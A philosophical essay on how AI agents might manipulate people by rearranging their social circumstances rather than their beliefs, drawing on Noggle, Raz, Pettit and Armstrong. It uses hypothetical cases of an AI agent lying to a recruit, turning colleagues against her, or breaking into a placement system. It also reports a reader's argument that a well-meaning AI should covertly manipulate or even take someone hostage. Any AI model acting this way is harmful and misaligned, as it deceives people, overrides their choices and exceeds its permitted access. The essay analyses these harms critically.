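# AI manipulation of a person's social environment, as distinct from persuading the person

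## Changing a person's mind and changing their situation

An AI system can change what someone does by acting on their mind or on their social environment. In direct persuasion, it says or shows the person something that changes their beliefs, desires or emotions, and the means may be good (a sound argument) or bad (a lie). A person's social environment includes the people they deal with, how those people regard and treat them, and the options and disadvantages that result. A chatbot that talks to one user can affect that environment only through the user. An AI agent, which takes actions by itself over many steps, such as posting, emailing or opening accounts, can write to the user's colleagues directly.

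Philosophers and political theorists worked out the distinction for human manipulators, and one of their examples shows both routes in a single evening.

### Smith on the water tower

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow described a man called Smith who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. Smith tells the admitting officer that he has had another fight with his wife and that, unless the clinic takes him in, he will get drunk, start a brawl and end up in the emergency ward or jail. The officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened and Smith is not the kind of patient it is meant for. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later the police bring him back and report that they talked him down from the tower. They suggest keeping him overnight for observation, and the clinic admits him.

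Rudinow thought Smith had clearly manipulated both the policemen and the officer. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, uses the case to show that Smith does two different things. He changes what the policemen believe, since they now think he is a suicide risk, and he changes what the officer can reasonably do. The officer need not have changed any opinion about Smith. Smith told the officer the whole plan before carrying it out, and it still worked.

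Noggle reads the case as one in which the officer has no viable alternative left. This is open to doubt, because the officer could repeat Smith's threat to the policemen and hope that they take Smith away again. But sending home a man just brought down from a tower is a serious risk, even with good grounds for thinking the climb was a performance. On Noggle's reading, Smith removes the officer's other options by deceiving the policemen.

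### Tricks, traps and agendas

Noggle uses the term "psychological manipulation" for influence that works on the target's state of mind, as Smith's does on the policemen. His political example is the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion while a voiceover insinuates that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Smith uses situational manipulation on the officer, which means getting one's way by changing the target's circumstances instead of the target's mind. Legislators do the same with a wrecking amendment, a clause so unappealing that a bill's supporters vote against their own bill. The amendment really has made the bill worse, so they are voting rationally and not out of confusion.

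Gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, also changes the situation, but it can make a different party win without changing how anyone votes. Noggle treats this as a separate kind of situational manipulation, in which changing the circumstances is enough to determine the result. It can be called "outcome control".

He compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap. A trap removes options, whereas a trick leaves them all open and gets the target to choose the one the trickster wants. The comparison also explains why the two so often occur together, since a trap works best on prey that does not see it, and hunters therefore disguise traps or lure the animal in. The comparison is a little too stark for some cases. A wrecking amendment leaves people free to support the bill but makes it no longer worth supporting. Manipulation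 of a person's social environment probably usually takes this milder form, because colleagues who turn cold toward someone rarely exclude them entirely.

The political scientist William Riker collected cases of outcome control in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) and described what they have in common as "structuring the world so you can win". He saw nothing wrong in it. One of his cases concerns the chairperson of an aviation club, who arranges the votes on which planes to lease so that his own favourite comes out on top. A club of three members and three planes is enough to show how this can be done. Suppose the members rank the planes as follows:

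- the first member prefers X to Y and Y to Z;
- the second prefers Y to Z and Z to X;
- the third prefers Z to X and X to Y.

When three members vote on two options at a time, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. A chairperson who wants X puts Y against Z first, lets Y win, and then puts Y against X. One who wants Z starts with X against Y. All three members vote sincerely in both cases, and the order of the votes determines which option wins.

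Riker defends the chairperson on the ground that, where no plane is the group's choice independently of the procedure, the chairperson hijacks no common will. He could not have built a neutral agenda had he tried, so he has no reason to pick an order that works against himself. The argument is decent for the aviation club but weaker for electoral districts, to which Riker also applied it. Noggle objects that the absence of one correct map does not make every map equally legitimate, and that a map that disenfranchises a group of voters differs from one that gives them seats in rough proportion to their numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) uses an example to make the same point about influence in general. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, and he uses the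 crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. The fact that he could not avoid bumping into people does not excuse bumping his rival off the train.

### One result, three ways of getting it

A numerical example separates the kinds more clearly than the political examples do. Ruth has offers from two research groups. She knows that a place in group A is worth 10 to her and a place in group B is worth 6, so if left alone she picks A. Suppose an AI agent is recruiting for group B. It might falsely convince her that the people in A are unpleasant and that a place there is worth only 5. It might instead write to the members of A and turn them against her, so that a place there really would be worth only 5. Or it might get into the placement system and register her with B regardless of her answer.

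| What the agent does | What picking A would bring her | What she thinks it would bring | Her pick | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | A | 10 |
| Convinces her that A is worth 5 | 10 | 5 | B | 6 |
| Turns the members of A against her | 5 | 5 | B | 6 |
| Registers her with B regardless | 6 | 10 | A | 6 |

In every version with interference, Ruth ends up in group B and is 4 points worse off than she would have been without it. The agent has also defeated what the political theorist Robert Goodin called her putative will, the choice she would have made had nobody interfered. Someone who looked only at where she ended up could not tell these versions apart.

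The three cases differ in what goes wrong. When the agent lies to Ruth, she reasons correctly from a false premise and chooses a place worth 4 points less to her than the one she could have had. When it turns the members of A against her, she makes no mistake. B is better than A by a point, she sees that it is, and more careful thinking would only have confirmed her choice. When it tampers with the registration, she still picks A, but her pick has no effect. She falsely believes that her answer counts, but the agent doesn't need her to believe this and would get the same result even if she knew everything.

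Neither route is bad in itself. If A had really been worth 5 and Ruth had overrated it, the agent would have told her the truth and left her a point better off. The agent could also have helped by changing her situation. If it had found money to raise B from 6 to 11, she would have picked B and ended up a point above her original best option. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to stay late in summer. She can argue that shoppers are out later and that there are commissions to earn, and if that fails she can offer overtime pay. The argument changes how the team understands its options, while the pay changes the options themselves. The paper counts both as persuasion because the manager acts openly and the staff remain free to decline.

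### What the truth would give back

We can roughly distinguish the versions with a disclosure test, which checks whether telling the person the whole truth would restore the choice they had. If Ruth learns in time that the stories about group A are false, she has her original choice again, 10 against 6. If she learns that an AI agent has turned the members of A against her, she understands why they are cold, but they are still cold and A remains at 5. If she learns about the registration, she knows that her answer has no effect, but it will still have none until somebody repairs the system. Smith himself ran the test on the admitting officer by announcing what he was about to do, and this did not restore the officer's choice.

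Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, propose their own "hypothetical disclosure test", which measures how manipulative an influence is. The check on Ruth is narrower. It tests whether the damage lies in what she believes or in what she can do, and it can be wrong even about that.

Guilt is the main difficulty in using disclosure to tell whether someone has influenced a person's mind or changed their circumstances. One spouse may guilt-trip the other, who sees what is happening and still gives in. A child may nag openly for ice cream. Both act on the mind, but telling the target the truth undoes neither, because the target already knows it. So when disclosure fails to restore a choice, that does not prove that someone has changed the circumstances. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, suspect that open guilt-tripping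 is usually a covert attempt that the manipulator has failed to hide. That may describe some spouses, but not the child, who isn't trying to hide anything.

The truth can also undo a change of circumstances, if the right people learn it. The members of group A turned against Ruth because of what the agent wrote to them. Once she knows this, she can show them the evidence, and A may climb back towards 10. In that case her option returns because they learn the truth, so she depends on their believing her. The truth about group A is also of little use to Ruth after she has signed with B. And the test doesn't show whether anyone has been wronged. The sales team knows all about the overtime pay, and knowing about it does not restore the old terms, but nobody has wronged them.

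An agent can make a person believe her situation has changed without changing it. Suppose the agent leaves the members of A alone and sends Ruth forged messages in which they appear to complain about her. She now thinks A is worth 5 when it is still worth 10, just as when the agent lied to her about unpleasant colleagues, and learning the truth would correct her mistake. Similarly, the dealership manager in Susser and colleagues threatens to fire staff whom she has no power to fire, or holds a convincing but fake gun to their heads. Her staff would call this coercion, but Susser and colleagues classify it as deception because she has left their real options unchanged and damaged their understanding of them.

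Manipulation that starts by changing a person's beliefs can end up changing her situation too. If Ruth reads the forged complaints and treats her future colleagues coldly, they may well really turn cold toward her. A would then be worth less to her, and correcting her beliefs later would not fully restore its value.

Changing a person's mind and changing their situation can be hard to tell apart in cases of peer pressure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's running example, Irving wants to change Tonya's plans, and one of his tactics is to convince her that her friends will scorn her if she goes ahead. If they would not, he has given her a false belief. If they would, and he had no part in it, he has told her something she might want to know. But if he first turned the friends against her plan, his warning is true because he made it true. Another of his tactics is to threaten to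 end his own friendship with Tonya unless she does as he wants. The threat adds a real consequence to her plan and also plays on her feelings, so it belongs on both sides of the distinction.

### The quarrel over the word

People have long disputed which of these things count as manipulation. Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, complained that it was among the least studied of the concepts related to power and control. Much work has followed, but Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, finds that a broad philosophical theory is still missing. Much of the disagreement is about the admitting officer, while nearly everyone can agree that Smith manipulates the policemen.

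The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of manipulation excludes the officer's case. He wrote that manipulation, "unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options"; it perverts the way a person reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. This fits the policemen well but not the officer, whose way of reaching decisions remained sound. If Raz is right, what Smith did at the clinic desk should be called something else, perhaps coercion.

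Susser and colleagues reach a similar result by different reasoning. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Smith told the officer everything, so by their definition he did not manipulate him. If Smith left the officer no acceptable alternative, he used coercion. If he did leave one, the nearest category is persuasion by open incentive, which fits a man on a water tower poorly. Overtime pay and a gun to the head both fit easily into their scheme, but openly worsening someone's options without forcing them fits less well.

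Susser and colleagues are right that knowing about influence matters. They argue that people who see that someone is trying to influence them can weigh that fact along with everything else, which makes the decision their own again, while hidden influence takes that authorship away. Concealing the purpose can be enough. If the alcohol lobby turned out to have paid officials to put graphic warnings on cigarette packs in order to drive smokers to drink, the public would rightly feel manipulated by warnings it had read many times. By that standard, an agent that secretly sets group A against Ruth is influencing her covertly. Elsewhere, though, Susser and colleagues say that coerced people face constraints and manipulated people do not, and Ruth faces a constraint that someone has hidden from her. The problem is harder once she finds out. The influence is no longer hidden and her decision is fully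 her own, but group A is still worth 5, so disclosure has not restored her options.

Ware's own definition covers changes to a person's options. On Noggle's summary, A manipulates B when A changes B's tastes or choices by restricting or "structuring" B's alternatives, B does not know or does not understand how this is happening, and A would normally bear moral responsibility for the result. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, goes further and counts altering incentives as one of the central types of manipulation. One of his opening cases is a legislator who undermines the alliance between two colleagues, knowing that each will then need him as a partner. Nobody has to persuade the colleagues to work with him, because losing their alliance gives each of them a reason to. This is about as pure a case of working through a person's social environment as the literature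 offers. Both Ware and Whitfield can therefore explain why Smith's change to the officer's alternatives looks like manipulation.

Yet both also require concealment. For Ware, the influence must be hidden, and for Whitfield, the manipulator must obscure the intention and make it deniable. Smith's announcement meets neither condition, so the officer's case is again excluded. Goodin's definition, power used deceptively and against the target's putative will, also excludes it. Noggle objects that all such conditions misplace the fault. Politicians who gerrymander have good reason to pretend that they are tidying up a map, just as car thieves have good reason to work unobserved. Concealment helps them, but it is not what makes their actions objectionable, and a party that gerrymanders openly has still rigged the districts.

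Rudinow, who invented Smith, defined manipulation as either deceiving the target or playing on a supposed weakness of theirs. The policemen were deceived. The officer's case can only fall under weakness, and it is a stretch to call it a weakness that a clinic cannot easily turn away a man the police have brought in. Noggle's more recent theory (2025) treats all manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. When someone gives in to pressure, the mistake is acting against their own better judgement. This fits the parent who buys the ice cream but not the officer, who judged that Smith now had to be admitted and acted accordingly. Bioethicists have often used a broader definition, which counts everything between rational argument and irresistible threats as manipulation. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes this division as the predominant one in the field. It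 may cover the officer's case, but it would also make offering overtime pay a form of manipulation.

Unlike the others, Riker readily used the word "manipulation" but denied that it names a wrong. He has a point about Smith. If Smith had come back with a letter from his doctor, he would have changed the officer's situation just as much, and nobody would have objected. The objection must therefore be to how he changed it. He deceived the policemen, took a bed that a clinic short of beds had reasonably refused him, and used an emergency procedure to overturn an ordinary refusal. Noggle suggests that much situational manipulation may be wrong for that last kind of reason, as a power grab that exploits rules never meant for the purpose. He leaves open whether it is then the same phenomenon as psychological manipulation or a different one with the same name.

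Whether an influence is called manipulation may matter less in practice than the dispute implies. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. With Smith's policemen, the feature is a false belief, and the objection to planting false beliefs is familiar. The officer, however, believed nothing false and chose sensibly among the remaining options. If Smith wronged the officer, it was by deciding which options would remain. Noggle accordingly says the harm to autonomy, a person's governing of their own life, lies in closing off options that the person might otherwise have chosen.

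## Why arranged circumstances can undermine autonomy

Someone whose options have been closed off can still think just as well, so closing them off seems to damage autonomy only if autonomy requires more than thinking for oneself. Joseph Raz, whose narrow definition of manipulation leaves out the admitting officer, gave the best-known reasons to believe it does, using two imaginary people in his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

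The Man in the Pit has fallen down a hole and will spend the rest of his life there, unable to climb out or get help. He has food and, once he is used to the place, he does not suffer. But he can only decide whether to eat now or a little later, or whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, so she never gets to think about anything else.

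Raz thought that neither the man nor the woman was autonomous. There may be nothing wrong with the man's mind, and the woman is probably more resourceful than most people. But the man has only trivial choices, and every choice the woman makes is about surviving the next hour.

### Raz's three conditions

Raz describes an autonomous person as "part author of his own life", so he is mainly concerned with whole lives and long stretches of them. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, sets out the three conditions that Raz thinks such a life requires. People need certain mental abilities, including rational competence, the ability to plan and some self-awareness. They also need an adequate range of options, and independence, which means that others do not coerce or manipulate them.

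Raz requires the options to include choices with large and lasting consequences, such as friends and careers, as well as small ones, such as when to comb one's hair. They must also be varied enough for people to use the capacities they have a natural drive to use, for instance by moving around and exercising their imagination. And people must not have to make every choice with the aim of keeping the life they have. The Hounded Woman is the extreme case. A milder one is the pianist whose fingers somebody threatens to break unless he obeys. He could live well without the piano, but Raz still counts his options as inadequate because all but one would probably end the life he has.

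Other people can deprive someone of a career or a marriage without physically harming them, because many options exist only as long as others recognise them. To use one of Raz's examples, someone can design buildings regularly without being an architect. Similarly, living with a partner is not the same as being married. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* applies a similar idea to "normative powers", which are powers to change what people owe one another, for example by making a promise or giving permission. People have these powers partly because others accept their authority to use them, and their autonomy suffers when others stop accepting it. If an AI agent convinces a researcher's colleagues that she is unreliable, she can still make promises, but her colleagues will no longer rely on them when making plans.

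Nobody arranged the circumstances in the pit and island cases, so they show why options matter but not why it matters who took them away. Raz's condition of independence covers that. In a passage quoted in Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz writes that independence "attests to the fact that autonomy is in part a social ideal". Burra reads Raz as holding that deliberate interference always invades a person's autonomy, while natural conditions that leave someone with the same choice need not. Suppose a storm brings a tree down across the only road and a driver cannot leave home. If a neighbour had felled the tree to keep her there, she would be just as stuck, but the neighbour would have decided how she spent her day. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (Enoch, 2025) concludes that Raz's account is "deeply relational", perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated.

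This case also shows a gap in Raz's definitions. The neighbour has not threatened the driver or manipulated her in Raz's sense, which means tampering with the way she makes decisions, so by those definitions she is still independent. Raz's remark about deliberate interference leads to the more sensible answer, and it applies to arranged circumstances in general, whatever they are called.

### Forming a will and carrying it out

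Noggle makes the more limited claim that situational manipulation only closes off options, which describes Smith's admitting officer well. Noggle therefore prefers to say that it limits or impedes autonomy, and keeps "undermining" for damage to how people decide what they want to do. Psychological manipulation does this damage by changing what they want to do for reasons that have little to do with the facts or their deeper aims. Turning someone away from an earlier intention is not harmful in itself, since a good argument does that too.

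Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, gives a person's options a larger role. He grants that autonomy requires a certain psychological structure and the exercise of certain capacities, but denies that these are sufficient. A man could have both to an exemplary degree in surroundings where somebody else steers how he uses his capacities. Wall also imagines a person who has almost no options but happens to lead the life they want. They would choose this life if they could, but they have no control over whether they get it. Wall thinks this self-satisfied life still falls short of a life on one's own terms.

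Wall's and Noggle's views can both be right about the arranged choice. On either view, the target reasons soundly but has less power to act on that reasoning. However, Wall is describing a person's life while Noggle is describing a decision, and this difference becomes important when the arrangement lasts.

### Sour grapes

Over months or years, the options people have tend to change what they want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation and illustrated it with the fable of a fox who finds that he cannot reach some grapes and decides he does not want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains how Elster distinguished this from learning. A fox who tasted the grapes and disliked them would have learned something, but Elster's fox turns away from them unconsciously because wanting what he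 cannot have is unpleasant.

Whoever moved the grapes has therefore changed the fox's will without speaking to him. The same can happen to the researcher whose colleagues no longer trust her. In the first week she wants to work with them and can't. After a year she may no longer want to, and may sincerely say that she never cared much for that kind of work. Telling her colleagues the truth would then reopen an option that no longer attracts her. Noggle's distinction between forming a will and pursuing it is still useful, but an arranger who at first only blocks the pursuit can later change the will without doing anything more.

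Philosophers disagree about how much this damages autonomy. Martha Nussbaum describes an Indian woman, Vasanti, who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Some theorists treat such preferences as the clearest cases of a lack of autonomy. Marilyn Friedman answers that a woman who stays with an abusive husband may have thought hard about it and rejected the alternatives, which would be enough for autonomy. Pettigrew (2024) reports in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that David Enoch has proposed a criterion for when choices made from adaptive preferences are not fully autonomous, and that choices meeting it lose some of their usual protection against interference. An uncomfortable consequence is that someone who has already lost options to one arranger, and has adapted, would have a weaker claim to be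 left alone by the next.

The wider family of views behind this dispute is called "relational autonomy". Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited a 2000 collection with that title, sorted out feminist critics' objections to older theories, chiefly to their picture of an autonomous person as self-sufficient and cut off from social ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the replacement theories into causal and constitutive accounts. On a causal account, people learn to run their own lives partly through relationships with parents, teachers and friends, and may not develop the capacity for autonomy without them. On a constitutive account, the right social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, who holds such a view, says that autonomous people have "de facto power and authority" over the choices that give their lives direction. A slave lacks that power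 even if he thinks clearly and is content.

Noggle could accept a causal account without changing his mind. He would only have to add that limiting people's options for long enough may weaken their ability to form a will at all, which is an empirical question. Oshana's view is harder for him to accommodate, because she holds that the lost power is itself a loss of autonomy. Uma Narayan disagrees with Oshana. She writes about the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion, know how much it limits their education and mobility, and also value the standing it gives them. She would count any normal adult's choice as autonomous if the person has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces them. By her standard, the researcher with the cold colleagues remains fully autonomous.

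Critics often complain that accounts like Oshana's make too few people autonomous. Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, accepts that many people lack autonomy and calls this "a problem for the world rather than the theory". He also argues that such accounts do not invite paternalism, because they reject the power relations that paternalism needs. This defence is reasonable where the constraint shapes a whole life, but it is weaker for a single arranged choice. Oshana treats autonomy as a lasting condition of a person, and someone whom an AI agent has steered away from one research group or apartment usually still has power over most of what matters to them.

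### Pettit's doorkeepers

The political philosopher Philip Pettit starts from freedom and gives little weight to the distinction between influencing a person's mind and changing their situation. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he distinguishes three ways of interfering with a choice: removing an option, replacing it or misrepresenting it. Locking a door removes the option of walking through it. Imposing a fine for walking through replaces that option with a worse one, walking through and paying. Falsely telling someone that the door is locked misrepresents the option. All three ways in which an AI agent got Ruth into group B are on this list.

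Of the kinds of interference Pettit lists, replacement matters most for a person's social environment. When the agent turned the members of group A against Ruth, it replaced a friendly group with a hostile one. Pettit does not count an ordinary reward as interference if the person may decline it, because the old option remains available alongside the new one. Overtime pay therefore does not count as interference, while a fine does.

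Pettit also argues that a person can be unfree without being interfered with. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes a slave whose kindly master never interferes and lets him go where he likes and do what he likes. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly not free, because the master could interfere whenever he wanted, and the slave does as he pleases only with the master's permission. He therefore rejects the definition of freedom as the absence of interference. He calls the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. Pettit calls this idea of freedom republican because he traces it to Roman and early modern republics, where a free person was one who had no master.

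Isaiah Berlin, who compared freedom to a set of open doors, held that people cannot make themselves free by ceasing to want what lies behind a closed one, as the fox in the fable does with the grapes it cannot reach. Pettit agrees and adds that they cannot make themselves free by flattering the doorkeeper either. A slave who keeps his master in a good mood has more open doors than one who does not, but he has them because he watches his master's moods, and having to do so is part of what is wrong with his position.

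On this view, an AI agent that has unchecked access to a person's contacts has already changed that person's position before it writes to anyone. Seth Lazar has made related arguments about the power of online platforms. Pettit counts the power to interfere as domination only if it is uncontrolled. Otherwise, any office gossip who could turn colleagues against a newcomer would dominate the newcomer, and any landlord who could make a tenant's life unpleasant would dominate the tenant. The gossip's power is checked because she risks her own reputation and the newcomer can answer back. Such checks are a matter of degree, so domination has to be one as well. The case of the slave, where there are hardly any checks, makes domination look more clear-cut than it usually is.

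### Choosing the only thing one could have done

It is possible to control a result without controlling the decision that leads to it. In a 1969 paper, Harry Frankfurt imagined that a man named Black wants another man to perform a certain action. Black can make him do it, by threats, drugs or whatever else is needed, but would rather not reveal his involvement, so he waits to see what the man decides. The man decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

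In Frankfurt's example, a man does something that Black would have made him do if he had not chosen to do it himself. Frankfurt held the man fully responsible, even though he could not have avoided doing it, because Black played no part in why he acted. Frankfurt was arguing against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, and philosophers still disagree about whether the example succeeds. For arranged circumstances, the example more simply illustrates that someone can control an outcome without influencing the person's decision. For example, a landlord might secretly make sure that a tenant's lease cannot be renewed, while the tenant, unaware of this, gives notice because she wants to live by the sea.

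Wall considers someone in much the same position, who thinks they have several options, weighs them up and picks the best, which happens to be the only one they had. When they find out, they judge that their choice lacked something important, although they would have made it anyway. Wall agrees, because autonomy depends partly on what they could have done had they decided differently. So a person can be responsible for a choice and still be less autonomous than they believed. An arranger who defends himself by saying that the target decided freely may be right that she is responsible for the decision, but he may still have reduced her autonomy.

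### Petrov's breakfast

Most of these arguments predate any machine that could rearrange someone's life. Armstrong, in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a discussion he developed with Rebecca Gorman, asks what freedom an AI should leave people. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 saw a satellite warning of five incoming American missiles and decided, against orders, not to pass it on. Armstrong presents the incident in six versions:

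1. It happens as it did in history.
2. It is still going on, and Petrov has not decided yet.
3. It is over, but nobody else knows what he decided.
4. Observers know that he would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge.
5. Some entity gave him the porridge deliberately, in order to determine his decision.
6. A man with a gun forced him not to pass on the report.

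Armstrong argues that Petrov is no less free in versions 1 to 3, because what other people know cannot reduce his freedom. Version 4 feels more troubling, although it too only adds knowledge. Something has clearly gone wrong in the cases of the deliberate porridge and the gun, which he calls manipulation and coercion. The man at gunpoint can still choose, in the philosophical sense, between reporting and dying. Armstrong infers that the freedom worth protecting depends partly on things outside a person's head.

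Armstrong thinks an AI could avoid coercion fairly easily, because people notice when their options narrow. If they do not notice, he suggests, it is manipulation, which is harder to avoid. For example, an AI butler that knows how porridge affects Petrov still has to serve him something, and sending him to work hungry would also affect him. Keeping the butler ignorant of these effects would be foolish. Armstrong therefore proposes a kind of indifference, where the AI knows how its actions affect people's decisions but ignores that influence when choosing what to do.

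Requiring an AI to be indifferent to a person's choices comes close to identifying what is wrong with turning colleagues against someone to make her leave. An indifferent AI would have no reason to write to them, since it could not count her leaving as a benefit. But the requirement has two weaknesses. It rules out helping people decide well, because that also means choosing an action for its effect on a decision. It also doesn't prevent damage that the AI has no interest in. If an AI ruins a researcher's reputation while promoting a rival's work, indifference to her choices would not stop it, because it isn't trying to influence them.

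One reader of the post proposed that an AI manipulates someone if it steers them to the same action whatever they wanted beforehand, as when everyone who asks for help choosing shoes comes home with blue ones. Another replied that the shop may only stock blue shoes. In that case the customer's options are narrow, but nobody has steered her. If the salesman has hidden the brown shoes, he has steered her, even though she reasons just as well and leaves with the same pair. A third reader suggested that the butler could explain to Petrov what breakfast will do to him, so that he could resist it. Explaining would work well against the effects of breakfast, but it would help him less if the butler had told his superiors that Petrov was a drunk and that they should ignore his reports.

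### Rival shops and friends who move away

People change one another's circumstances all the time, and mostly nobody minds. A new bakery takes customers from an older one across the street. A woman takes a job in another city, and her best friend has nobody to spend Sundays with. If these changes do not violate anyone's autonomy, why should it be different when an AI agent makes a research group less pleasant?

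The best explanation for why arranged circumstances can undermine autonomy is that the agent arranging them aims to bring about a particular decision by the person. Suppose a new bakery takes customers from an old one. The new baker wants customers, and he would have everything he wanted even if the old bakery stayed open. Now suppose instead that a developer wants the old baker's building, so he opens a cheap bakery across the street, at a loss, to make her sell. She sees the same falling sales in both cases and may make the same decision for the same good reasons. But the developer's plan fails unless she decides to sell, so he is using her judgement to get the building and relying on her to judge well.

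Blumenthal-Barby discusses a serious challenge to this answer, raised by Frankfurt and the philosopher Sarah Buss. Everyone's desires and decisions come from circumstances they did not control, and Frankfurt thinks it doesn't matter whether natural forces or other people's designs produced those circumstances. Blumenthal-Barby is ambivalent but offers a counterexample. A patient may know too little about the risks of an operation because it is new, or because her doctor has withheld the information to get her to agree. She is equally ignorant in both cases, but only in the second has someone imposed his will on hers. Blumenthal-Barby suggests that this difference matters to autonomy because people are more likely to reject a decision once they learn that somebody else directed it.

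Asking whether a person would disown her decision on learning how it came about works better for withheld information than for arranged options. Suppose a surgeon withheld no information from his patient but had quietly cancelled the only alternative treatment. On learning this, she would be furious with him. She might still think surgery was the right choice out of what was left, so she would have no reason to disown the decision itself, but she would object that he had set the terms. Wall would give this objection less weight than Raz does, because he concludes that interference by people matters less to the value of someone's options than philosophers commonly maintain.

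Aim is also too broad a criterion. In one of Blumenthal-Barby's cases, a wife buys a new lawn mower because she knows her husband loves tools and will then mow the lawn. She is aiming at his will, and so is a friend who moves away partly in the hope that somebody will follow. Excluding such cases requires asking what people are entitled to do, and the friend is entitled to live where she likes. Blumenthal-Barby considers what people can reasonably expect in a given relationship, and notes that they expect this sort of influence from spouses and shopkeepers but not from doctors or governments. An AI agent deployed by a stranger usually has no relationship with its target that could create such expectations.

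Entitlement sorts the cases well, but it weakens the explanation. If an arrangement violates autonomy only when the arranger had no right to make it, someone must first decide whether the arranger had that right, and autonomy can no longer explain why the arrangement is wrong. Burra uses Alan Wertheimer's work to raise a parallel difficulty for Raz. Wertheimer surveyed coercion in contracts, marriage, plea bargaining and other areas of law, and concluded that whether something counts as coercion is largely the result of a moral inquiry and cannot be the basis for one. Aim and entitlement are more useful when kept separate. Aim explains why an arrangement affects the target's autonomy as well as her prospects, and entitlement helps to decide whether that was wrong. On this view, the wife with the lawn mower does interfere a little with her husband's decisions, but in a way that their marriage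 allows.

People can also lose autonomy even when nobody targets them. Wall thinks that an environment which supports autonomy has a conservative side, in tension with the way markets destroy old ways of life as they create new ones. The old baker may be less the author of her life after the honest competitor opens, though nobody is to blame, just as the Man in the Pit lost his autonomy to bad luck.

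### Is it only freedom that people lose?

Some philosophers would say that arranged circumstances can reduce a person's freedom without undermining their autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, freedom generally concerns the ability to act without constraints, whereas autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentic. Blumenthal-Barby makes the same distinction. She treats whether an influence blocks or burdens options as a question about liberty. Her questions about autonomy are whether people know that someone is influencing them, and how, and whether they would approve. On this view, a person who knows exactly what an arranger has done, and chooses sensibly from the remaining options, has lost some freedom but no autonomy.

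Defenders of Raz can reply that people need options to shape their own lives, and his example of a man trapped in a pit makes this hard to deny. But Raz requires an adequate range of options, and most arranged choices still leave people with an adequate range. The researcher can still join other groups and pursue a career. If she has lost autonomy in a single choice like this, it cannot be because she has too few options.

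A better reply is that arranging a person's circumstances can undermine her independence. Burra explains that, on Raz's view, coercion subjects one person's will to another's and can insult people by treating them as if they were not autonomous, even when the consequences are slight. An arranger does something similar without making threats when he determines what a person will do by determining what it would be reasonable for her to do. Raz would not accept that this is merely a loss of freedom. But if a storm had closed the same option instead, she would have had the same choices and desires. Anyone who thinks that autonomy concerns only a person's desires and abilities will therefore conclude that she is equally autonomous in both cases.

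Objectors who deny that arranged circumstances undermine autonomy have the stronger argument when the choices are short and isolated. In those cases, the harm is fully described by saying that a person lost an option nobody had a right to take. Adding that she lost autonomy mostly identifies who took it. Their argument is weaker when lost options start to change what she wants over time, because this damages the independence and authenticity of her desires, which the objectors themselves count as autonomy.

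### Kind arrangers

Arranging a person's circumstances may be objectionable even when it improves things. One reader of the Petrov post thought an AI that wished people well should serve the porridge, and even take Petrov hostage if there was no better way to prevent a war. The reader pointed out that people pay therapists, teachers and fitness instructors to change them for the better, and credited the ban on lead with halving crime, which is a large and disputed claim. Armstrong agreed that saving the world was a clear case in the AI's favour, but he still wanted some protection from manipulation for its own sake.

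Some writers are reluctant to judge arranged circumstances by their results alone. Nudges are small changes to how choices are set up, meant to help people choose well without forcing them. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2024) argues that even the best nudges are in tension with autonomy, though this alone does not settle their moral status. Adding options can also do harm. Wall says that an enticing option, like the sirens' song that Ulysses could not resist, can draw people away from the life they want to lead, so they may be better off with fewer options.

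Pettit's example of the kindly master gives a different reason for suspicion, which is that the beneficiary depends on the benefactor staying kind. This explains why people might object to an AI agent that quietly manages their friendships, even if every change so far has been for the better. They cannot tell what it will do when its instructions change. But this reason doesn't apply to all help. Someone who pays once, anonymously, for a poor student's place at a better school has arranged her circumstances but has no power over her afterwards, so he is not her master. Raz also accepts that the state may sometimes reduce people's options to promote their autonomy, and he thinks that coercion by an ideal liberal state committed to autonomy would not insult anyone.

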